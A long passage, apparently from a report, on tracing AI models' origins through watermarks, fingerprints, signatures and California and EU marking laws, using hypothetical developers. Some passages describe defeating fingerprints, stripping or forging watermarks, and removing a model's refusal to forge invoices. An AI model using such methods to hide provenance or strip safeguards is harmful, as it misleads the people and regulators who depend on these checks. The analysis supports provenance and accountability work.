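Larkfield can use a watermark as evidence when a downstream developer hides where a model came from, though the watermark doesn't give Larkfield credit, because readers can't see it. If Kimi K2.5 had carried a durable watermark, someone could have tested Composer 2's answers for it without intercepting Cursor's internet traffic. Cursor's extensive further training might have weakened the mark, but a developer investigating a product can collect many answers and test them together.

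Pooling texts makes a large difference. Suppose fine-tuning has left Porter Clinical with only a slight preference for green tokens, so that they make up 30 per cent of its output instead of the 25 expected by chance. In one email of 200 tokens, *z* is about 1.6, too low to flag. In fifty such emails together, *T* is 10,000 and *z* is about 11.5. The true figure would be lower, because business emails repeat the same phrases and the formula treats every token as separate evidence. Even so, a mark too weak to help a supplier with one email may be strong enough for Larkfield to show that Dunmore's product came from Porter. Fine-tuning therefore does less to weaken a developer's claim to credit than to weaken the public's ability to check a particular message.

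The supplier also depends on Larkfield to run the test. With OpenStamp, the developer keeps the original weights and offers detection as an online service. Larkfield would have an obvious reason to be slow or vague if the test showed that Porter had probably written a fraudulent email. If Larkfield published the key instead, anyone could run a green-list test, but it would also be easier to avoid or imitate the mark.

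A supplier who doesn't know which model to suspect would have to try many detectors. If fifty developers each offered a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the detectors' errors were unrelated, an email written by a person would have about a 39 per cent chance of setting off at least one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more marked emails. A fraudster can also choose an unmarked model, so the public would benefit much more if most developers used watermarks. This is one argument for making them a legal duty.

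If a watermark lowers a model's quality, it affects everyone who uses the model. The loss is often small. In tests by te Lintelo and colleagues, accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 0.4 per cent. But the agent that Xue and colleagues watermarked became 8.4 per cent less accurate at its tasks. Forty hospitals might reasonably refuse a purchasing agent if the watermark that lets Larkfield prove where it came from also causes it to make more mistakes.

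Users' privacy depends on how many keys the developer uses. If every copy of Porter carries the same mark, detecting it identifies the model but not a person. But Zhao and colleagues found that a detector for one key rarely flagged text marked with another, so Larkfield could give each registered customer a copy with its own key. That would help Larkfield find out who leaked a restricted version. If a nurse used the hospital's copy to help write an anonymous complaint about unsafe gloves, Larkfield could also tell the hospital that the complaint came from the hospital's system.

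The test can also expose people, because a supplier who asks Larkfield to check an email must share its contents, including any confidential prices. A single key for each release would be enough for both credit and public detection, without identifying individual customers. An independent laboratory could hold that key, run the tests and then delete the emails, so suppliers would not have to trust the company whose product they suspect.

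## Fingerprints and provenance tags: tracing a model to its source

Larkfield may want to know whether a whole product, not just one email, came from Porter. Sometimes whoever copied a model leaves an obvious clue, like the identifier that exposed Composer 2. In 2024 a team released a model called Llama3-V without saying they had derived it from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They admitted it after public scrutiny and withdrew the model, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. If Brack leaves no such clue, Larkfield will need a fingerprint to trace the product.

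Some fingerprints are features that training leaves in any model, and Larkfield can look for these even in a model it published years ago. Others are marks that a developer must implant before release by changing the weights. Xu and colleagues judge both kinds by whether the owner can reliably find them, whether they harm the model, whether they survive alteration, how hard they are for others to spot, and whether unrelated models lack them. Research papers tend to report at length on whether fingerprints survive alteration, but only briefly on whether unrelated models lack them.

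### Comparing the weights

If Brack publishes Quartermaster's weights, Larkfield can compare them with Porter's. A number-by-number comparison fails if someone has removed layers or reordered the weights, so researchers look for features that survive such changes.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, proposed one such feature. A language model is a stack of layers, and in many current models each layer contains a grid of weights called the gate matrix, which controls how strongly signals pass through part of the layer. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The method takes the largest singular values in each gate matrix (128 of them in the main test), divides each by their total to get its share *p*, and calculates

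*f* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The result is roughly the number of directions that matter. If four directions each have a share of 0.25, *f* is 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, *f* is about 1.2.

The program then splits the layers, in order, into eight groups and averages *f* within each group, so every model has eight numbers however many layers it has. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists, which is 1 if the lists have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none.

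In a test of 29 pairs of models, the method cleanly separated related models from unrelated ones. Nine pairs from the same family, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, scored at least 0.97. The other six related pairs scored at least 0.91, and most of them involved compression, the removal of weights or layers, or training on another model's outputs. The highest score among the 14 unrelated pairs was 0.23.

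The results were less clear-cut in a larger test of 120 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, the method detected 27 of the 30 related pairs (90 per cent), but it also matched four of the 90 unrelated pairs (4.44 per cent). Eight numbers provide little evidence, and two unrelated models could score highly just because *f* rises steadily with depth in both.

Someone who knows the method can also attack it. He and colleagues altered the strongest directions in one model's gate matrices. This lowered the model's similarity to its source to 0.89 and raised its perplexity (its error in predicting text) by only 3 per cent. They did not test merged models, so it is unclear whether the method would recognise Porter Clinical.

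A high score also doesn't show which model came first, because the calculation gives the same answer in either order. It doesn't show that one model came from the other either. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored 0.9999 against each other, although neither descends from the other. Porter Clinical would probably also match any other product built on Porter, so Larkfield would need release dates or training records to work out which model came from which.

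### Asking the model questions

Dunmore might keep Porter Clinical on its own servers, where Larkfield can only send it questions. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, describe a way to verify ownership from a model's answers without having marked the model beforehand.

Larkfield would start with a multiple-choice question that Porter normally answers with B, and choose an answer Porter is very unlikely to give, say D. A program then searches for a string of odd text that makes Porter answer D when placed before the question. Larkfield collects 20 such prompts, keeps them secret, and later counts how often the suspect model gives the chosen answers. A derivative tends to respond to the odd text as its source does, while the text should have little effect on an unrelated model. The search has to stop early enough,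 because a prompt that makes Porter too likely to answer D can start to make unrelated models answer D too.

Wu and colleagues tried this on four source models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, testing 9 to 16 derivatives and 8 to 11 independent models for each. They report an average AUC of 0.986, meaning a randomly chosen derivative would outscore a randomly chosen independent model about 99 times in 100. In the easiest family, derivatives gave the chosen answer 68 per cent of the time on average and independent models 10 per cent. For Llama 3 the averages were 45 and 29 per cent, or about nine answers in 20 for derivatives and six for independent models. The ranking may still be good, but a difference of three answers in 20 would be weak evidence for Larkfield to take to court.

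Implanted fingerprints give a clearer result because the developer chooses what to look for. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIMPRINT, which uses 192 ordinary questions with two acceptable answers each, such as whether to take an umbrella or a raincoat on a wet walk. A secret list assigns a 0 to one answer and a 1 to the other. The developer edits one layer of the model to change its preference on about half the questions, so that all the answers together spell out a code containing the developer's name. Every eight answers form one symbol, and the code includes enough spare digits to recover the name if 8 of the 24 symbols are wrong or 16 are missing.

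*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROSE, a method that trains a model to structure its concluding sentences in secret ways when it answers questions on one subject, such as medical diagnosis. An investigator asks the model 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts the conclusions that have a secret structure. A count above 22 is a match. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to turn scrambled strings back into readable text. Only someone with a secret key can produce the right strings.

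| Method | Models marked or used as sources | Reported detection | Alterations it survived | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting (unmodified model) | 4 | Average AUC of 0.986 | Fine-tuning, removal of weights, merging | No single rate reported |
| iSeal (implanted) | 12 | 100% | Fine-tuning, attempts to unlearn the mark, edited answers | None with guessed keys |
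| PROSE (implanted) | 3 | 57 of 57 tests | Fine-tuning, compression, removal of weights, rewording | None of 3 unmarked models |
| SIMPRINT (implanted) | 3 | 100% in every test | Fine-tuning, merging, compression, removal of weights, rewording | None of 3 unmarked models |

These figures come from each method's own inventors. When Hong and colleagues tried iSeal, it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time on an unaltered Llama model with 8 billion weights, and it failed completely on all three of their models after merging. They had a rival method to promote and may not have set iSeal up well, but a developer should still test a fingerprint on its own model before relying on it. SIMPRINT looks the most promising for Porter Clinical because it survived merging even when the marked model contributed only a fifth of the merged model. But its inventors applied only one alteration at a time, so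 their tests don't show whether it would survive the three that Dunmore applied in a row.

PROSE and the counterfactual prompts can also detect when a rival has trained on a model's answers without copying its weights. Sun and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 examples, only 5 per cent of which were on the marked subject. Of the new model's 100 conclusions, 57 had a secret structure. As with a watermark, such a match doesn't prove that the rival's product contains Porter's weights.

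Implanting a mark can make the model worse for everyone who uses it. On one set of language tests, iSeal lowered a Mistral model's score from 64 to 55 per cent, though a larger Llama model lost only one point. SIMPRINT lowered average scores by no more than two points.

### Tags and signatures

It is much easier to ask Dunmore where its model came from. Hugging Face lets people who upload a model name its base model and say whether they fine-tuned, merged or compressed it. An honest developer can fill this in within a minute, but many don't. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the site's metadata often omitted how models had been derived, and they paid trained annotators to fill in the missing details for 2,875 popular models. A declaration can also be false. For example, Brack could list Porter as the base of some weaker model to benefit from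 Larkfield's reputation.

A cryptographic signature makes a tag harder to fake. Larkfield would run Porter's files through a hash function, which turns them into a short string called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. Larkfield would then sign the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the files are exactly the ones that the holder of Larkfield's private key signed.

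Brack can delete the signature in a second without affecting how the weights run, so a missing signature proves very little. To forge one, he would need Larkfield's private key or a different set of files with the same hash. With sound modern methods, neither is practical unless he steals the key, so a valid signature is strong evidence that Larkfield signed the files. The hospital also has to get the public key from a source it trusts, or Brack could supply his own key and call it Larkfield's.

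A signature doesn't show that the signer trained the model or that the model is safe. It also stops matching after any change, including harmless compression, so it can't be used to recognise Porter Clinical. It works well for a hospital that wants to confirm it has the version Larkfield tested. In a sense, the signature protects Porter's integrity, though anyone can still alter a copy.

Signatures can record a model's descent if each developer adds one. Dunmore could sign a statement that lists its changes and identifies the files it used to make Porter Clinical by Porter's hash. Anyone could check that the statement was Dunmore's and that nobody had edited it. They would still have to trust that its contents were true, although Larkfield could use a fingerprint to test the claim that Porter Clinical came from Porter.

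Developers can attach similar records to what a model produces. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed metadata in images, videos and documents. The metadata can record which software made a file and how people edited it, and includes a hash that ties the record to the content. A purchase order for surgical gloves may be too short and formulaic to carry a watermark, but it could carry this kind of record. The record is lost if someone copies the order's text into a new document, and some websites strip metadata from every file people upload.

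Larkfield cannot sign those orders itself. If it shipped a private key with Porter, everyone who downloaded the model would have the key, and Brack could sign forged invoices in Larkfield's name. Dunmore or the hospital would have to sign the orders with a key kept on its own system. This is probably better for the supplier, which needs to reach whoever placed the order more than it needs to know who trained the model.

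### A false accusation in Seoul

On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, who runs the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Upstage was competing in the government programme for home-grown models, which required teams to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found a 96.8 per cent similarity in certain weights. Upstage opened its training records at a public session on 2 January. The next day Ko apologised for the sudden accusation and said he had published it before checking further.

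Ko's mistake was using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, to compare the LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals inside each layer. These weights are nearly all positive and often close together, so almost any two lists point in roughly the same direction. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives −1, which means the adjusted lists point in exactly opposite directions.

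Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published this correction itself in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Removing the averages lowers the similarity between Solar and GLM from between 0.95 and 0.99 to about 0.01, while a model that another developer had fine-tuned from GLM stays at about 1.0. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model also had a raw similarity of 0.99 to both Solar and GLM, so a single comparison with Phi would have exposed the problem before anyone accused Upstage.

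Upstage could clear its name quickly because it had kept its records. Digital Today reports that the company disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 industry and government officials, while about 2,000 people watched online. A hobbyist who trained a model two years ago may have kept neither. In the Douyin case, Yiruike's lack of training evidence counted against it, but so did the close similarities between the two models. An accuser should first show that the two models match far more closely than unrelated models do. The accused should have to open its records only after that, preferably to an independent examiner who keeps them confidential.

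### Accusers who cheat

Ko made an honest mistake, but a developer can also produce false evidence deliberately. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an accuser can depart from the agreed procedure without detection and find inputs that incriminate unrelated models. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers such inputs early and then claims other developers' models as they appear. If Larkfield were dishonest, it could do this by running the search for counterfactual prompts too long, until the prompts work on many models.

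Implanted marks can be falsely claimed in a different way. If Larkfield could choose SIMPRINT's secret list after seeing a rival's answers, it could assign the zeros and ones to spell "Larkfield". Hong and colleagues therefore require the developer to submit a hash of its name and secret to a timestamping service before releasing the model. The hash reveals neither, but changing the secret later would produce a different hash.

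A registration date alone would not stop the scheme in *FIT-Print*, because that accuser also registers first. Somebody independent also has to choose the questions, or at least test them on many unrelated models. Xiong and colleagues give this job to a registration authority, which issues the key and the test texts, and to a judge, who alone asks the questions. They argue that fingerprints of unmodified models are especially easy to claim falsely, since anyone with access to Porter can extract one. Their arrangement requires an institution that all developers trust, and someone has to pay for it.

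### Searching two million models

As with watermark detectors, even a low false-match rate produces many false matches if Larkfield tests enough models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, according to Longpre and colleagues. Suppose Larkfield tests two million models, 500 of which are undeclared derivatives of Porter. Its method detects 90 per cent of derivatives and falsely matches one unrelated model in 10,000.

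The test finds 450 of the 500 models derived from Porter, but it also matches about 200 of the 1,999,500 unrelated models. Roughly three in ten of the 650 matches are false. If Larkfield sent a takedown notice for every match, about 200 developers would have to defend models they had built without Porter.

No method described here has been shown to have a false-match rate as low as one in 10,000. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to compare about 30,000 unrelated models without a false match, and the largest test of the spectral method had 90 unrelated pairs. At the rate found in that test, the same search would produce about 89,000 false matches. PROSE's threshold is meant to keep the rate below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 2,000 false matches. False matches would probably also cluster, because if one popular model falsely matched Porter,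 most of its derivatives would too.

Larkfield can do much better by starting with a reason for suspicion. If it tests only 2,000 purchasing agents, and 400 derive from Porter, it should find 360 of them and will probably make no false matches. A second test also helps, provided the two methods don't tend to make the same mistakes. For example, Larkfield could search by weights and then ask the matching models secret questions. A match from a blind search of the whole site should lead to a second test before any takedown notice.

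### Is tracing easier on downstream developers than a ban?

Under a ban on modification, Dunmore would have needed Larkfield's permission to make Porter Clinical. With tracing, Dunmore can add hospital records and Spanish and compress the model, as long as it doesn't hide where the model came from. Larkfield doesn't need to forbid any of those changes to get credit or to let hospitals know which warnings apply to them.

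The difference shrinks if Larkfield's licence forbids damaging its fingerprint. Dunmore doesn't know where a secret fingerprint is, so it can't tell which training might weaken it. It could lose its rights by accident, much as it could under NVIDIA's guardrail clause. A fairer term would forbid only deliberate removal, or require Dunmore to declare the base model and make Larkfield responsible for ensuring the fingerprint lasts.

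Larkfield could also use a fingerprint to enforce a ban, since it must recognise a model as Porter before it can object to hidden changes. Dunmore's freedom under tracing therefore depends on what Larkfield may do after a match. A wrong match also harms people who never used Porter, whereas a ban in a licence applies only to those who took the model.

Tracing adds nothing in Quartermaster's case, because its page already lists Porter as its source. It is more useful when a developer has hidden a model's origin and the model's flaw is unintentional. If Larkfield discovers that a supplier's email can make Porter reveal a buyer's budget, it can look for products derived from Porter and warn the hospitals using them, without asking Dunmore to undo any changes.

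## Laws that turn these controls into duties

To trace a derivative, Larkfield depends on marks and records that Dunmore and Brack can leave out. California and the European Union now require some marks by law. Both had to decide who is responsible when someone alters a released model so that it stops marking its output, and their initial answers differed.

### California's hidden disclosure

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) became operative on 2 August 2026, seven months later than planned. On 30 September the state rewrote much of it through Senate Bill 1000, which took effect immediately, so the original version applied for less than two months.

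The Act covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but Senate Bill 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) removed that threshold. TechInformed points out that although the definition includes systems that write text, the duties apply only to images, video and audio. They therefore don't apply to Porter's emails and orders. If Quartermaster typed a forged invoice into an email, the Act would not require a mark, but it might if Quartermaster generated the same invoice as an image of a scanned page.

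Suppose Larkfield also publishes Easel, an open-weight model that makes images for hospital leaflets. As far as technically feasible, Larkfield must put a hidden disclosure in every image that Easel creates or alters, except for minor changes such as cropping. The disclosure gives Larkfield's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether Easel created or altered the image. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Larkfield must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct people to someone else's.

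No current technique fully meets that standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, warns that common screenshot tools can strip a watermark from an image, and that someone can give a real photograph a false mark by running it through an AI system. A supplier could do this to a hospital's photograph of torn gloves and then dismiss it as fake.

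A developer the Act covers faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Thirty days without a required disclosure could cost Larkfield $150,000. Only the state's attorney general and lawyers for cities and counties can sue for the penalty.

Now that the threshold is gone, small developers have the same duties as large ones. The hair designer who shares a model that generates Afro hair textures probably counts as someone who produces a generative AI system, even if only a few hundred people use it. She can rely on someone else's tool to read the marks, but she still has to make her model mark its images.

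A compulsory mark can also harm the person who uses the model. Disability Rights California told the committee that some people with conditions such as motor neurone disease speak through AI voices. Marking that audio could present a person's own words as synthetic and reveal the disability. The state exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology from the requirement until 2029, and set a $50,000 penalty for developers who falsely claim the exemption.

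### Ninety-six hours to revoke a licence

Under the original Act, a developer that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to include the disclosure. The developer had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had removed this ability. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

Suppose Brack downloads Easel in August 2026, deletes the step that writes the disclosure, and publishes the result as Plain Easel. At nine on a Monday morning, a customer sends Larkfield the link, and Larkfield's engineers confirm the change within minutes. Larkfield has until nine on Friday to revoke Brack's licence. It revokes the licence by email on Tuesday, which fulfils all its duties under the Act.

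By then, 300 people have downloaded Plain Easel. Their copies still work as they did on Monday, and Larkfield doesn't know who they are. The duty to revoke doesn't apply to them because it covered licensees who had modified the system, and these people only downloaded it. Brack has to stop using Plain Easel, and public lawyers can ask a court to make him stop, but neither step removes the copies on other people's computers.

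The rule also conflicted with many open licences. Apache 2.0, for example, grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so if Larkfield had released Easel under it, the Act would have required Larkfield to withdraw a permission it had promised never to withdraw. The contract term was a problem even for licences that don't mention revocation, because the Open Source Definition requires a licence to allow modification, and deleting the disclosure step is a modification. A large developer could have avoided the conflict by writing its own licence for image models, but that would have discouraged the use of standard terms that downstream developers already understand.

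Henderson and Lemley objected to the Act in 2025 because it relied on private terms that might not be enforceable. Their objection is a good one, though the Act did not depend wholly on Larkfield's rights. It required a licensee to stop after revocation, and the state could enforce that requirement even if Larkfield had no copyright. But the requirement applied only to a "licensee", so someone who had never accepted a licence could argue that it did not cover them.

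### The rule since September

Senate Bill 1000 replaced the contract term with a requirement that Larkfield tell licensees about the duties in the Act when it licenses Easel. If Larkfield knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified Easel so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to notify the licensee of the violation. A licensee notified of a violation has 96 hours to repair the system or to stop using and sharing it, including any copies or modified versions, and must report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, Larkfield must inform the attorney general.

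On the earlier timetable, Larkfield learns of Plain Easel at nine on Monday and has until nine on Thursday to notify Brack. Brack then has until nine the following Monday. A week may pass before Larkfield has anything to report, and people can keep downloading Plain Easel in the meantime.

This version is easier to reconcile with an irrevocable licence, because Larkfield can send a notice without revoking anything. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes were meant to fit common licensing practices. When the committee wrote its analysis in June, the bill still required certain licence terms. The trade group TechNet complained that the bill made developers police their customers, and asked for direct duties on licensees. The final law partly meets that request, since the statute itself now requires a licensee to repair the system or stop, and a licensee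 who ignores this duty risks a civil penalty.

If Larkfield wants Plain Easel to disappear, it should send Brack a notice, because ending his permission may achieve less. The duties to repair, stop and report begin when a licensee receives a notice, and the new law omits the sentence that ordered a licensee to stop after revocation. A developer that only wants to be rid of the matter could therefore revoke a licence of doubtful legal effect and do nothing more.

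The law also says that developers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. This spares Larkfield from having to inspect thousands of derivatives, but a developer that never looks has nothing to act on. Larkfield might decide not to use a fingerprint to search for derivatives, because a match followed by a quick test could start the 72-hour period. If Brack publishes from an anonymous account, he may not be identifiable.

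The new law can be read more simply. Brack arguably "produces" a generative AI system himself when he publishes Plain Easel, and since September he no longer needs a million users to be covered. If so, he must include the disclosure even if he never accepted a licence, and each day without it counts as a separate violation. This reading would answer much of Henderson and Lemley's objection. But the statute doesn't specify how much someone must change a system to have produced a new one, and a court might decide that deleting one step is too little.

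### Sites that host weights

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars sites that offer source code or weights for download from "knowingly" making available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures. Senate Bill 1000 kept this rule.

The rule fills part of the gap in the Plain Easel example. Larkfield can send Hugging Face the evidence, and once Hugging Face knows that the model doesn't mark its images, it must stop offering the model. The rule applies even if Brack is anonymous, and it also covers the accounts that repackage his model. But the 300 people who already have copies can still use them or upload them to a site that ignores California law.

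The hosting rule may harm people who have never removed a disclosure. Many small image models have none because, until September, the law did not require their makers to include one. A site that receives a complaint about such a model has good reason to delete it before investigating. It would be fairer to give the maker a few days to add a disclosure, as a licensee gets after a notice, but the rule doesn't provide for this.

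The same 2025 law addresses the loss of provenance tags when people upload files. From January, social media sites, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they also must not knowingly strip it.

### What Europe asks of open-weight developers

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificial. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes three of the experts who drafted Europe's marking code as calling the European rules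 "aligned" with California's. But the European duty also covers text, so it matters much more for a purchasing agent.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Signatories generally have to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) takes "very short" to mean under 200 tokens.

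Many of Porter's emails would be shorter than that, as would nearly all its orders. Even if an email were longer, a supplier who found it suspicious might not be able to check the watermark, because the code lets signatories restrict detection for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The code allows this because the results are less reliable for plain text, and the restriction is a sensible precaution against false accusations.

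By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service. If this succeeds, a supplier or investigator will not need to try each developer's detector in turn. It won't help with a model whose watermark someone has removed.

Larkfield's duties depend on what it publishes. Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, and weights on their own are a model rather than a system. If Larkfield releases Porter together with the software that reads catalogues and sends orders, it is probably providing a system. An open-source licence would not exempt it, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. If it publishes only the weights, the main duty falls on whoever builds a system with them. The code lets developers of such models sign voluntarily and encourages them to build in watermarks and supply detectors,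 to help companies like Dunmore comply.

Earlier drafts were stricter for open-weight developers. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft suggested that they encode marks in the weights during training and recommended terms that prohibit people from altering or removing watermarks. Freshfields reports that the final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. Most signatories must still prohibit deliberate tampering with metadata marks, but those that release a model or system under a free and open-source licence need only state in the documentation that users should leave the marks alone.

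The draft's integrity term has become advice, at least for open-source releases. This was probably the right decision, because ordinary fine-tuning can erase a text watermark from the weights, and a strict duty would have made Larkfield responsible for a mark that Dunmore could destroy by accident. The code also makes an allowance for signing keys when a system runs on a user's own machine, where the developer can't keep a key secret. However, a fraudster can read the advice in the documentation and delete the marks anyway.

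Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their outputs. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Four months gave providers of hosted systems time to update their servers. If Larkfield had released Porter as a complete system in June, it could have published a version in November that marked its outputs, but the copies already on hospitals' computers would not have changed. The Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 are not binding (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Transparency*, 2026), so the courts will have to settle how far a developer must go to deal with old copies it can't reach.

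### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Dunmore builds Porter Clinical and sells it under its own name, so in Europe it is the provider of that system. It is responsible for marking the system's outputs, however little of Porter it changed. It may rely on Larkfield's watermark if that survives, but it is still responsible if the mark is missing.

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to a company that changes such a model significantly enough to become its provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the rough test of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document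 its own training and data, not the original developer's.

If Porter took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. Dunmore's training on hospital records might take 10²⁰, which is one ten-thousandth of that. Cursor is a rare example of a company that exceeded the threshold. It says it put about three times as much computing into Composer 2 as had gone into the Kimi base, which is about nine times the threshold for that model.

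Counting calculations is much easier than measuring how far a model's abilities have changed, and it spares thousands of small downstream developers from paperwork meant for large ones. But it is a poor guide to danger, since removing Porter's refusal to forge invoices might take even less computing than Dunmore's training did. The one-third figure is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that a change that took little computing had significantly altered a model's systemic risk. That term refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, though, so it probably would not cover a purchasing agent that helps clerks commit fraud.

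### Who should answer for the change

| | Original California Act | California since 30 September 2026 | EU Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs covered | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Original developer's duty after learning of a change | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end permission or send a notice | No specific duty to act against the modifier |
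| Modifier's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Repair or stop within 96 hours of a notice, and report | Mark outputs, if it provides the modified system |

California's original approach was practical in that Larkfield is easy to find, has money to pay a penalty, and understands Easel better than a regulator does. One letter to Larkfield could in theory deal with many licensees. But Larkfield gave up control when it published the weights, so the law made it responsible for using a power it no longer had. The threat of a penalty could also push developers to keep models closed, which would hurt honest downstream developers far more than it would hurt Brack.

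Europe's approach puts the duty on the company that can fulfil it. Dunmore knows what it changed and can add a new mark before selling the product. It also has customers in Europe and something to lose if it doesn't comply. The approach works much less well against an anonymous hobbyist in another country, whom a European regulator may never find.

Senate Bill 1000 has brought California's law closer to Europe's, with the original developer acting more as a messenger. That seems a better role, because Larkfield may be the first to hear about Plain Easel and can pass on what it knows with little effort. A stronger law would make the modifier's duty independent of any licence and let the original developer report directly to the host and the attorney general, without the one-week wait. It would still need the rule for hosting sites, because the site may be the only party a regulator can reach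 when the modifier is anonymous.

The marking rules serve people who need to know whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI system. California's legislature mentioned fraud, extortion and election integrity. Europe's duties on model providers require documentation meant to help regulators and the companies building on a model understand what it can do. Neither set of rules specifically protects Porter's refusal to forge invoices, and a forged invoice could still carry an intact watermark.

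California's hidden disclosure looks a little like an author's right to credit, since it puts the developer's name in every image. But Larkfield can't decline the credit, as an author can by publishing anonymously, even if it would prefer not to be associated with the pictures. It also can't waive the disclosure for a favoured customer or sue Brack under the Act for leaving it out. The duty binds Larkfield too, so it may not delete the disclosure step from its own model. If Dunmore trained Porter Clinical to insult suppliers but kept every required mark, Larkfield would have no grounds for complaint under either law, however much its reputation suffered.
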